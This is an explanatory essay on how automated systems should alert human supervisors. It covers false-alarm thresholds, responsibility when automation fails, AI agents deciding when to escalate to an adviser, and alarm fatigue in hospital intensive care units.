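# Alerting design and responsibility in the human supervision of automated systems

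## What an alert asks of a human supervisor

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets the goal, watches the machine work, adjusts it now and then, and steps in when something goes wrong. Power stations, chemical plants, airliners and factory robots run this way for much of their working time, and some cars and computer programs now do too. No supervisor can watch everything at once, so these systems send alerts. An alert is any signal that requests a person's attention, decision or action, such as an alarm bell, a warning light, a request to take back the steering wheel, or an on-screen box with "allow" and "deny" buttons.

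The term "supervisory control" comes from the management of people. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare the supervisor of a machine to a manager who gives general directions, leaves the staff to turn them into detailed actions, and gets back a summary of the results. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also reads its sensors, acts, reads the sensors again and adjusts without new instructions. A household thermostat does this on a small scale. The simplest human intervention in the report is a lift operator pressing a button to reopen the doors after seeing a passenger about to step in.

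Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. Alerts matter most when the supervisor moves from monitoring to intervening. A supervisor who has been watching closely may not need an alert, but one who hasn't depends on it even to learn that something needs doing.

### Why a machine calls a person, and what it does meanwhile

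A system may alert its supervisor because it is uncertain. For example, a program that reads X-rays may find a shadow and estimate a 50% chance that it is a tumour, which is too high to ignore but not high enough for a diagnosis. A system may also issue an alert when the situation is clear but outside what its designers built it to handle, as when a car that can drive itself only on motorways reaches its exit. Another reason is imminent harm, as when an airliner is descending towards a hillside.

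These reasons for an alert leave the supervisor very different amounts of time to respond. The X-ray can probably wait until morning and a map shows the exit minutes ahead, but the hillside leaves only seconds. Several reasons can also arise in turn during a single event. Thickening fog can make a car's sensor readings doubtful, then become too thick for the automation to handle, and then hide a stopped lorry. Sending the alert at the first doubtful reading will disturb the driver on many evenings when nothing comes of it, but waiting for the lorry leaves the driver almost no time to respond.

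The designer also has to choose what the machine does about the problem. There are four options:

- Act silently. An autopilot corrects for a gust of wind and gives no signal.
- Act and inform. In an extreme emergency at a nuclear power station, electronics trigger the safety systems that insert boron rods and inject coolant, and the operators learn of it and take the follow-up actions.
- Ask and wait. A bank's computer holds an unusual payment until a clerk approves it.
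- Hand over control. An autopilot disconnects, sounds a tone and leaves the pilots flying.

A system that acts silently can hide a fault, though silence may seem the least trouble for everybody. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on industrial control rooms, that an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so keep the readings normal until the fault is beyond control. Asking the supervisor and waiting for an answer is safe only where delay does no harm, and handing over control works only if the supervisor can actually take over.

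Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends largely on how fast it develops. If operators can leave a failing process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If the failure takes a few seconds and comes without warning, the response has to be automatic, however much it costs to build. If engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

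### Hits, misses, false alarms and silence

An alert system sorts the world into trouble and no trouble, and it sometimes sorts wrongly. That gives four possible outcomes. Take a smoke detector in a kitchen. Suppose that it goes off in 95 per cent of fires and also, thanks to burnt toast, on 1 per cent of the evenings without a fire. Suppose too that a fire breaks out on one evening in a thousand. Over 100,000 evenings in many such kitchens, the count comes out like this:

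| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sounds | Hit: 95 | False alarm: 999 |
| Detector stays silent | Miss: 5 | Correct silence: 98,901 |

By ordinary standards this is a good detector, but only 95 of its 1,094 alerts are true, which gives it a positive predictive value of about 9 per cent. Its negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, is above 99.99 per cent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that both values depend on how common the trouble is as well as on the quality of the device, and that the rarer the trouble, the lower the share of true alerts. They add that people can learn these values from experience. A householder cannot measure the detector's hit rate as a laboratory would, but soon learns that toast usually sets it off.

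A designer can trade misses against false alarms by moving the alert threshold, the estimated probability of trouble above which the system sends an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

People respond to a smoke detector's silence as well as to its alarm. Compliance means acting when the system alerts, such as leaving the house when the alarm sounds. Reliance means not acting or checking while the system is silent, such as staying in bed without checking for smoke. A person can do one without the other. Someone whose detector goes off whenever they make toast may stop getting up for it but still sleep soundly when it is quiet.

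Manzey and colleagues credit the distinction to the engineer Joachim Meyer, who proposed that compliance depends mainly on false alarms and reliance mainly on misses. Several experiments support his proposal, but others found that false alarms affected both. A designer who accepts extra false alarms to avoid misses therefore can't assume that they will harm only compliance.

### From noticing to acting

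After an alert, a person has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use a similar sequence (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and note that a machine can take over any of these stages, partly or fully. A person who does all four has to finish them within the time budget, the time between the alert and the moment when it is too late to act. Somebody who has been standing by has to start from nothing and is slower at every step than somebody who has been doing the task by hand, who has done much of this work before the alert arrives.

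Bainbridge cites experiments on vigilance, the sustained watch for rare events, which found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot reliably watch for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm with a sound has to do it for them. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself has failed. Plants used to make operators write down the readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

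Understanding an alert takes longer than noticing it. A high-pressure alarm indicates that pressure is high but not why. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act immediately after a sudden alert doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information. Specialists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Slides by SA Technologies, a human-factors consultancy, describe it as difficulty detecting that a system has failed and working out its state. The causes they list include complacency, changes in the feedback people get, and receiving information passively rather than handling it actively.

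The person then decides whether to comply with the alert, ignore it, or check it against something else first. Someone in a kitchen can check a smoke alarm by looking at the toaster, but a guard monitoring a warehouse across town can see only its fire panel. Checking takes up some of the time available to respond, and it takes longer when the person must first remember which reading to consult, because people are slow to recall knowledge they seldom use.

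Supervisors also get worse at acting, because physical skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a beginner again. He may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction, and he needs further actions to undo the first ones.

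### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper is famous for tracing these difficulties to how designers divide work between people and machines. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to automate the operator's job, but they succeed only with the tasks they understand well enough to specify, and they leave the rest to the person. Automation therefore takes over the easy, everyday work, which also gave operators practice, and leaves them the hardest situations. When a plant does need a human to take over, something is probably wrong with it, and the operator needs to have more skill and less load than average. Automation tends to leave operators with less skill and more load.

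A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, then asks a person to check that those decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the person cannot follow the calculation in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

She suggested remedies such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for the worst cases has to teach general strategies. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the largest investment in training that person. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

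The paper is an argument based on earlier studies, mostly of industrial processes, and the times it gives, in minutes and half hours, do not apply to a car or a fighter jet. Its reasoning about lost practice applies much better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends that reasoning to the remedies. It argues that training, procedures and automation all treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control, although few of them would work without people's ability to vary what they do.

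### Four kinds of responsibility

When an alert comes and things still go wrong, the question "who was responsible?" has at least four meanings. Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned to a person in advance. Causal responsibility is the difference a person's own choices make to the outcome. Moral responsibility means being a fair target of blame or praise. Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court can enforce through damages or punishment.

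The guard with the fire panel has instructions to call the fire brigade within two minutes of any alert. One night a fire starts in the warehouse, and a defective sensor delays the alert by forty minutes. The guard calls within one minute of the alert, but the warehouse still burns down.

The guard fulfilled his role of responding to the alert. He had almost no causal responsibility for the loss, because by then the building could not be saved. The technician who fitted the sensor made a much larger difference, because the fire brigade would have come in time if the sensor had not been defective. But if no inspection could have revealed the defect, it would be unfair to blame her, since blame normally requires some control over what happened and some chance of knowing about it. A factory manager who knew that the batch was defective and shipped it anyway would deserve blame. A court might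 order the guard's employer to pay if its contract with the warehouse's owner guaranteed a working detector, even though nobody at the firm did anything wrong.

Ordinary speech does not clearly separate these meanings of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that people often use "moral responsibility" to mean an obligation. It distinguishes this from being properly accountable for an action, and both from merely having caused something.

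Automation most easily creates a gap between role and causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer give several causes. An operator may have a duty without the authority to carry it out, or have authority that is of little use because the system is too opaque. An operator may also be free to override every decision, yet chance and the machine determine the outcome almost entirely. In each case the law may still treat the operator as fully responsible, and the operator becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over.

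The car industry has a standard scale, published by the engineering body SAE International, that assigns roles to the driver and the system in advance. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains it in plain language. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, an alert to resume control. At Level 4, the system needs no human fallback within its set conditions, such as a particular service area.

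The driving automation scale describes what a system's design expects of people, regardless of what they do. Under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who fails to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, says a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control with or without a warning. At Level 3, the driver's duty seems to depend mostly on the alert. The Alliance's *Level 3 Automated Driving* mentions rare situations, such as a mechanical failure of the vehicle, in which the driver must take over and the system might not send a request.

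## When an alert is worth sending

Every alert takes some of the supervisor's attention, and a false alarm wastes it. Failing to alert the supervisor to a real problem usually does far more harm. A designer who can quantify both harms can calculate how likely a problem must be before an alert is worth sending.

Let p be the probability that something is wrong, given the evidence the system has. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. An alert is wasted if nothing is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence does harm if something is wrong, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

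p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The units used to measure the harm don't matter, because only the ratio affects the threshold.

This reasoning belongs to signal detection theory, which engineers first developed to decide when a blip on a radar screen was worth reporting. Hansman calls it the basis of alerting theory in the MIT lecture slides *Information & Signal Detection Theory*. However, the simple rule rests on generous assumptions: that somebody answers every alert, that the answer always comes in time, and that the system must either alert now or never alert.

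### When trouble is rare

If missing a real event is 100 times as bad as sending a false alert, an alert that only just clears the threshold has a 99 per cent chance of being false. Even a well-designed system can send mostly false alerts. Most of the kitchen smoke detector's alerts were false because fires are rare.

Suppose trouble occurs in 1 case in 1,000, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these cases and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 cases, it catches 99 of the 100 with real trouble and gives 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2 per cent of its alerts are true.

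Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent would barely change the share of alerts that are true, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise that share to about 17 per cent. Even very strict thresholds often leave most warnings false (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), and operators often respond slowly or not at all to warnings that are usually false.

By the simple rule, the detector is still worth having. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 100, the detector's mistakes over the 100,000 cases add up to 4,995 + 100 = 5,095. With no detector, all 100 troubles would be missed, for a loss of 10,000. The detector can therefore nearly halve the losses even though 98 per cent of its alerts are false, provided that people keep answering them.

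### When people stop answering

If people answer only half of this detector's alerts, they act on about 50 of the 99 real ones. Interruptions from false alarms still add 4,995 to the total loss, and the unanswered and missed troubles add 5,050. The total of 10,045 is slightly worse than having no detector.

Now compare it with a stricter setting of the same device, which catches only 55 per cent of troubles but gives false alarms in just 1 per cent of harmless cases. Suppose that people answer 90 per cent of its alerts, because more of them are true. The figures are invented, but they show how the ranking can flip:

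| Setting, per 100,000 cases | True alerts | False alarms | Share true | Cost if people answer every alert | Cost at the supposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 4,995 | 2% | 5,095 | 10,045 (half answered) |
| Strict | 55 | 999 | 5% | 5,499 | 6,049 (90% answered) |

In use, both settings prevent the same amount of harm, but the sensitive one causes five times as many false alarms, even though it looks better on paper.

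To account for this, let r be the probability that a person answers an alert and prevents the harm. The threshold then becomes C_FA / (C_FA + r × C_miss). With the costs above, a response rate of one half raises the threshold from about 1 per cent to about 2, and a response rate of one in ten raises it to about 9. But r also depends on the threshold, since people learn from the alerts they get, so the designer can't treat it as a fixed value. Somebody has to test people and device together at several settings.

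Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, make the same point about a smoke alarm. An alarm set to detect the faintest smoke may go off so often that residents ignore it, and more of them may then die in fires than with a less sensitive alarm. They also doubt that each tool has one best threshold for everybody. They asked 47 people to correct passages with a simulated spell-checker, and varied its threshold and the difficulty of the passages. The more helpful setting depended on the combination of the person's ability and the passage. Among the more able participants, the more sensitive setting cut errors by 30 per cent on the easier passages.

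Gadala and colleagues don't claim that their spell-checker numbers would apply to a cockpit, and they illustrate why with collision warnings for drivers. Novices miss many dangers, which seems to call for a sensitive setting, but they may also brake sharply at a false alarm, which seems to call for one that warns less readily. Other studies have documented both effects, and only a test of the particular warning system can show which is stronger.

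### Waiting for certainty

In a developing situation, the system can also wait a few seconds before deciding whether to send an alert.

*Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) gives the example of an aircraft flying towards a mountain. Its autopilot may be about to climb over the top, or it may be in a mode that will fly the aircraft into the slope. An immediate alert would be safe but perhaps unnecessary. Waiting until the two paths separate would make it obvious whether an alert is needed, but would leave the pilots less room to escape.

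In a hypothetical case, the chance of the fatal path is 10 per cent, an unnecessary alert counts as a loss of 1, a crash counts as a loss of 100, and pilots who get the alert now will escape 99 times in 100. An immediate alert then has an expected loss of 1.0, made up of 0.9 for the chance that the alert is unnecessary and 0.1 for the remaining risk of a crash. If the system waits until it is certain, it avoids the unnecessary alert, but the pilots may have less chance of escape. If that chance has fallen to 95 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5, and the system should wait. If it has fallen to 80 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 2.0, and the system should alert them now.

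In both versions the probability of trouble is 10 per cent, and the simple rule's threshold is 1 per cent, so a system following that rule would send the alert immediately in both. In the first version that would be wrong. The rule only compares alerting now with never alerting, but the system could often send the alert a few seconds later instead.

James Kuchar plotted this trade-off on what he called the System Operating Characteristic curve. The horizontal axis shows the probability that an alert sent at a given moment would be unnecessary, and the vertical axis shows the probability that it would succeed. For an aircraft on course for a collision, an early alert sits at the top right, since it would almost certainly work but looks likely to be unnecessary. The point moves left as evidence accumulates and drops as escape becomes harder, reaching zero on both axes once the collision is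 unavoidable. The best moment for an alert is as near as possible to the top left corner, where the alert is both necessary and in time. Below the diagonal, an alert is more likely to cause a collision than to prevent one.

Kuchar (1997) calculates such a curve in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* by combining probabilistic models of the sensors, the vehicle's movement and the human response. The designer can then choose a threshold, or see whether improving the sensor would help more than changing the threshold.

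Real systems have handled the trade-off in different ways. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, compare three designs for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways:

- The Precision Runway Monitor alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths.
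- A NASA design called AILS projects the aircraft's paths forward and alerts the pilots when it predicts a near collision.
- A design from MIT calculates whether the pilots could still escape. It holds back the alert until the probability of a collision during the escape manoeuvre itself reaches 0.001.

The MIT design alerts when a safe escape route disappears. This builds the time budget directly into the threshold, which the other two designs do only roughly. It also gives up some control over false alarms, because the escape route can disappear on a flight that would have gone well anyway.

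### When the person has no time left

The chance that an alert succeeds depends on how quickly people react, and reaction times vary. Hansman's slides include a car-braking example from Kuchar. The time a driver has before braking must begin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, divided by the car's speed. At 30 metres per second, 120 metres from an obstacle, a driver who needs 75 metres to brake has 1.5 seconds.

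The slides use a distribution of response times that peaks at 1.07 seconds and has a long tail of slower drivers. On that distribution, the share of drivers who would brake in time is about 2 per cent with half a second's warning, 26 per cent with 1 second, 58 per cent with 1.5 seconds and 95 per cent with 3 seconds. These figures are for braking only, and a driver needs longer to take back control from an automated car.

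An alert with half a second left is nearly useless, however certain the system is. Once the time left is shorter than any human response, r is zero and only action by the machine can prevent the harm. This restates Bainbridge's point about fast failures in terms of expected cost. The alert may still help a driver brace or tell an operator what to do afterwards.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or automation should respond to a failure. It requires the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of failure. If correct decisions cost nothing, the better choice is the one with the lower total expected cost from misses and false alarms.

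In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 cases were real troubles. A person with plenty of time might miss 5 of them and react wrongly to 0.1 per cent of the harmless cases, while an automatic response might miss only 1 but act wrongly in 1 per cent of the harmless cases. If each miss counts as 100 and each wrong reaction as 1, the person's mistakes total about 600 and the machine's about 1,100, so the person should do the job. With only one second to act, the same person might miss 75 troubles, raising the total to about 7,600, and the job should then go to the machine.

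This result assumes that a wrongful machine action does no more harm than a false alarm, but it often does much more. A false alarm startles the driver, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end crash. If each wrongful action counts as 10 units of harm instead of 1, the machine's total rises to about 10,100, which is worse than leaving the rushed person in charge and slightly worse than no response at all. The designer then has to raise the probability of danger at which the machine acts. By the basic formula, this threshold should be about 9 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for an alert.

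Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to defend letting a machine take over authority on its own initiative. They argue that who should have the final say depends on the situation, while some designers hold that it must always be a human. The argument for machine authority is strongest when the time budget has run out. A rule that reserves the decision for a person who cannot make it in time amounts to a decision not to act. It also leaves that person with role responsibility for an outcome they had almost no causal responsibility for, as with the warehouse guard whose alert came forty minutes late.

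### An AI agent that asks for help

The same trade-off appears when an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, can pass the task to a more reliable adviser. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a threshold for this and calls the method Bayesian self-escalation. As the agent writes its answer, it keeps updating an estimate of its own chance of success from signs such as how evenly it is torn between possible next words. At step t, it should escalate if

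B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The symbols mean:

- B_t: the estimated probability, at step t, that the agent's finished answer will be correct
- q: the probability that the adviser's answer will be correct
- γ: the one-off cost of consulting the adviser, including the delay
- L: the cost of a wrong final answer
- T: the number of steps in the whole task, so that T − t is the number still to go
- κ: the computing cost of each further step by the agent

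The formula comes from comparing two expected losses. Escalating has an expected loss of γ for the consultation plus (1 − q)L, because the adviser may be wrong too. Finishing alone has an expected loss of (T − t)κ for the remaining steps plus (1 − B_t)L for a possible error. At the last step, no steps remain, so the agent should escalate when its chance of failure exceeds the adviser's chance of failure plus γ/L. With a perfect adviser, a loss of 1 for consulting and a loss of 100 for an error, this threshold is 1 per cent, almost exactly that of the basic rule.

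Like the basic rule, the formula ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and the penalties are 0.15 for a consultation, 1 for an error and 0.002 for each of 40 steps. The threshold at the first step is then 0.828. The agent's average chance of success is only 0.60, so it escalates 62 per cent of tasks at that step, before it has learned much about them. A more elaborate rule includes the value of the evidence that later steps will bring. It escalates 40 per cent of tasks instead of 68, incurs a lower total penalty, and gets 96.0 per cent of answers right instead of 93.4.

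Shaikh also tested escalation with real models, using a larger AI model as the adviser instead of a person. A small coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand any of 257 programming tasks to a 7-billion-parameter version. Alone, the small model solved 62.3 per cent of the tasks and the larger one 80.9 per cent. With escalation, the pair solved 74.7 per cent while generating about as much text as the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned many failing answers early. But the test covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks, and it used a single threshold tuned for the purpose, not the formula above or the more elaborate rule.

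The formula would fit a human adviser less well because it holds q fixed. A person who gets a hundred requests in a morning may answer the last ones with less care than the first, in which case each request lowers the value of the next.

### Bad probabilities and other people's costs

All of these thresholds need well-calibrated probabilities. A system is calibrated if, for example, trouble occurs in about 1 in 100 of the cases where it estimates a 1 per cent chance of trouble. A system that is confident but wrong will fail to send an alert when one is needed. Shaikh simulated this by making some of the agent's failures look like successes. When 30 per cent of failures looked that way, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, yet the agent escalated less often, with the rate falling from 47 to 37 per cent. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because the agent can't distinguish those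 failures from successes.

Calibration is hard to check for rare events because a real problem may appear only once in thousands of cases. Another difficulty, which Winder and Kuchar observe in the 2000 report, is that once an alert has changed what people do, nobody can see what would have happened without it. If pilots turn away after an alert and nothing happens, the alert may have saved them or may have been a false alarm.

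Meyer and Sheridan (2017) conclude in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users who set the threshold themselves often can't identify the best setting, even though they know their own work. People react strongly to false alarms, which makes the right setting harder to find, and they can't easily collect the information they would need. Somebody who used the detector from the base-rate example once a day would get a false alarm about every three weeks, encounter real trouble about every three years, and have the detector miss it about once in 270 years. Nearly all the alerts would be false, which would push almost anyone to turn down the detector's sensitivity.

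The experiments that Gadala and colleagues review support this. In one, people generally moved the threshold in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In another, they moved it in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time. In the spell-checker experiment, participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that had worked better for them.

Even a well-informed user may weigh the wrong losses, because the formula treats all losses as if they fell on one person. Suppose that a missed hazard does 20 units of harm to a driver and 80 to a pedestrian, while a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to the driver. The threshold is about 1 per cent if everyone's losses count but nearly 5 per cent if only the driver's do, and the pedestrian has no say in which is used. A manufacturer may err the other way. If courts make it pay for misses but not for false alarms, it has reason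 to set the threshold very low and leave its customers to put up with the interruptions.

Gadala and colleagues, citing Meyer and Sheridan, note that an adjustable threshold also lets an organisation shift responsibility for certain failures to its users. A hospital or carmaker could point out that the user had turned the alerts down, even if the user had no way of knowing where to set them.

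## Hospital monitors and the effect of false alarms

A monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sends an alert when a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, when the heart's rhythm changes, or when a sensor comes loose. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alert in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients sent 2,558,760 alerts that month. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed produced 187 audible alerts a day, or about one every eight minutes.

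Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the stored recordings, and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. One patient accounted for 45 per cent of these alarms, which could have distorted the result, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the others were too. Of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, 32 per cent were false, compared with 97 per cent of those for one kind of slow heartbeat.

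Many of the true alarms didn't call for treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly reported 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, one of whom lived to leave the hospital.

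These figures are more than a decade old and come from one hospital with one make of monitor, so they should not be read as a rate for wards today. Other counts vary with how researchers define a false alarm. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a week's count in a children's intensive care unit, where staff classed 68 per cent of 2,176 alarms as false and another 26 per cent as caused by their own handling of the patient. Only 5 per cent led to a change in treatment. Researchers are still studying the problem. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) examined its effect on staff.

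### What the monitor could have known

A monitor's own data often showed that its alarm was false. The San Francisco monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity from seven angles, called leads. A patient brushing his teeth can shake the electrodes enough to make six leads look like a lethal rhythm while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues could tell whether an alarm was true or false from the seven leads alone for 94 per cent of the alarms they checked. The patient with the most alarms had a weak signal in six leads and a good one in the seventh, and the monitor kept undercounting the heartbeats.

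Alarm settings also caused unnecessary alerts. One patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, throughout a six-day stay. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's standard limit was 130. The monitor sent an average of 211 alerts an hour, mostly for a condition the staff already knew about. Raising the patient's limit to 150 and changing the rhythm alarm to a silent message would have prevented many of these alerts, but nobody made those changes.

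### The cry-wolf effect

Hussain, Dewey and Weibel (2017), in *Reducing alarm fatigue*, describe a case from July 2010. An agitated patient in intensive care kept pulling the oxygen sensor off one finger, which set off an alarm each time, and the staff stopped paying attention. When the patient's heart rate and breathing later sped up and blood oxygen fell, alarms sounded for an hour without a response. By the time a critical alarm brought help, the patient had stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage.

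After enough false alarms, people respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by threatening people with a shock, and *Cry Wolf* (1984) collects the experiments. In one version, people received three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then put people under time pressure to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on action. The difference matters on a ward, where a nurse may still feel uneasy at an alarm but not get up.

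Later experiments measured how many alarms people answer. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. When half the alarms were true, for example, they answered roughly half. The rest of the students answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

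Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one, even though it feels like a sensible compromise, because it never does better than the better of two simpler policies, answering every alarm or answering none. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who answers 25 at random will catch about 6 real troubles, miss about 19 and make about 19 wasted trips. Answering every alarm means 75 wasted trips and no misses, while answering none means 25 misses and no trips. Answering every alarm is therefore best if a miss is more than three times as bad as a wasted trip, and answering none is best if it is less than three times as bad.

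A missed cardiac arrest on a ward is far more than three times as bad as an unnecessary walk to the bedside, so a nurse with unlimited time should answer every alarm. Nurses' time is limited, however, and *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that intensive care nurses already spend 35 per cent of their working time responding to alarms.

Manzey and colleagues saw more all-or-nothing behaviour than Bliss's team had. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies and deciding whether to rework containers that an alarm system had flagged as faulty. The share of true alarms was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, the 10 per cent group answered about 16 per cent of their alarms, and the 70 and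 90 per cent groups answered almost all of theirs. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some of them, and 3 answered practically all.

Ignoring the alarms was a reasonable choice in this experiment. Students lost two points for either missing a fault or making a needless repair, so those whose alarms were mostly false earned the most by ignoring them and doing the sums. The experiment therefore can't show how often a nurse would ignore an alarm that might mean death. It does show that the cry-wolf effect needn't involve laziness or confusion, since people may ignore an alarm system because they know it well.

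### What happens to trust in silence

If Joachim Meyer is right that false alarms reduce compliance but not reliance, a nurse whose monitor keeps giving false alarms will stop responding to its alarms but still assume that the patient is stable when the monitor is quiet. That would be the worst combination, because the nurse would not check on the patient between alarms either.

The chemical plant experiment supports him. Where a green light was correct at least 86 per cent of the time, every participant left the green-lit containers alone, even in the group where nine alarms in ten were false. When green lights were wrong more often, some participants overrode them. However, the groups with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses, so the design could have hidden some loss of reliance on green lights caused by false alarms. Manzey and colleagues treated this part of their work as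 exploratory.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested the effect of misses separately from that of false alarms. In a flight simulation, 65 students kept a cursor on target, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges for faults. One group watched the gauges unaided. The others had an alarm that gave no false alarms but missed 1, 2, 4 or 5 of every 16 faults. An eye tracker recorded where all the students looked.

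*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier account of the experiment, reports that people whose alarm missed 5 of 16 faults came to watch the gauges as much as people with no alarm. People with the two best alarms watched the gauges less. They also seemed worse at noticing faults the alarm missed. Participants with the best alarm noticed 51 per cent of these faults, compared with 75 per cent for those with the worst, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every group with an alarm still detected more faults overall than the group without one.

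So misses do reduce reliance, as Meyer proposed, but his claim that false alarms don't is weaker. Manzey and colleagues list several studies, published between 2007 and 2013, in which false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance, including one that Meyer co-authored. This makes sense if people form a general opinion of a device. A nurse who has a low opinion of the monitor may check the patient more often, even when no alarm sounds. That would protect the patient but use up the time the monitor was supposed to save.

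### Higher thresholds and longer delays

The most direct remedy is to send fewer alarms. Wider limits would have reduced the alarms for the patient with atrial fibrillation, but would also have delayed the warning if the patient's heart rate had risen from 130 to 145 for a new reason.

A delay works well for some alarms and badly for others. One of the San Francisco units used an alarm for shifts in the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace that can show poor blood supply. Doctors treat such a shift as a sign of trouble only if it lasts at least a minute, yet 91 per cent of the 6,196 alarms were for shifts of a minute or less. A one-minute delay would have removed nearly all of those, and the remaining 542 alarms would have sounded a minute later.

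Alarms for ventricular tachycardia leave less room for delay. Of the 168 true alarms, 143 were for episodes of less than ten seconds, so a ten-second delay would have removed 85 per cent of them. A 30-second delay would have removed 93 per cent, but it would also have postponed the alarms for all 12 life-threatening episodes.

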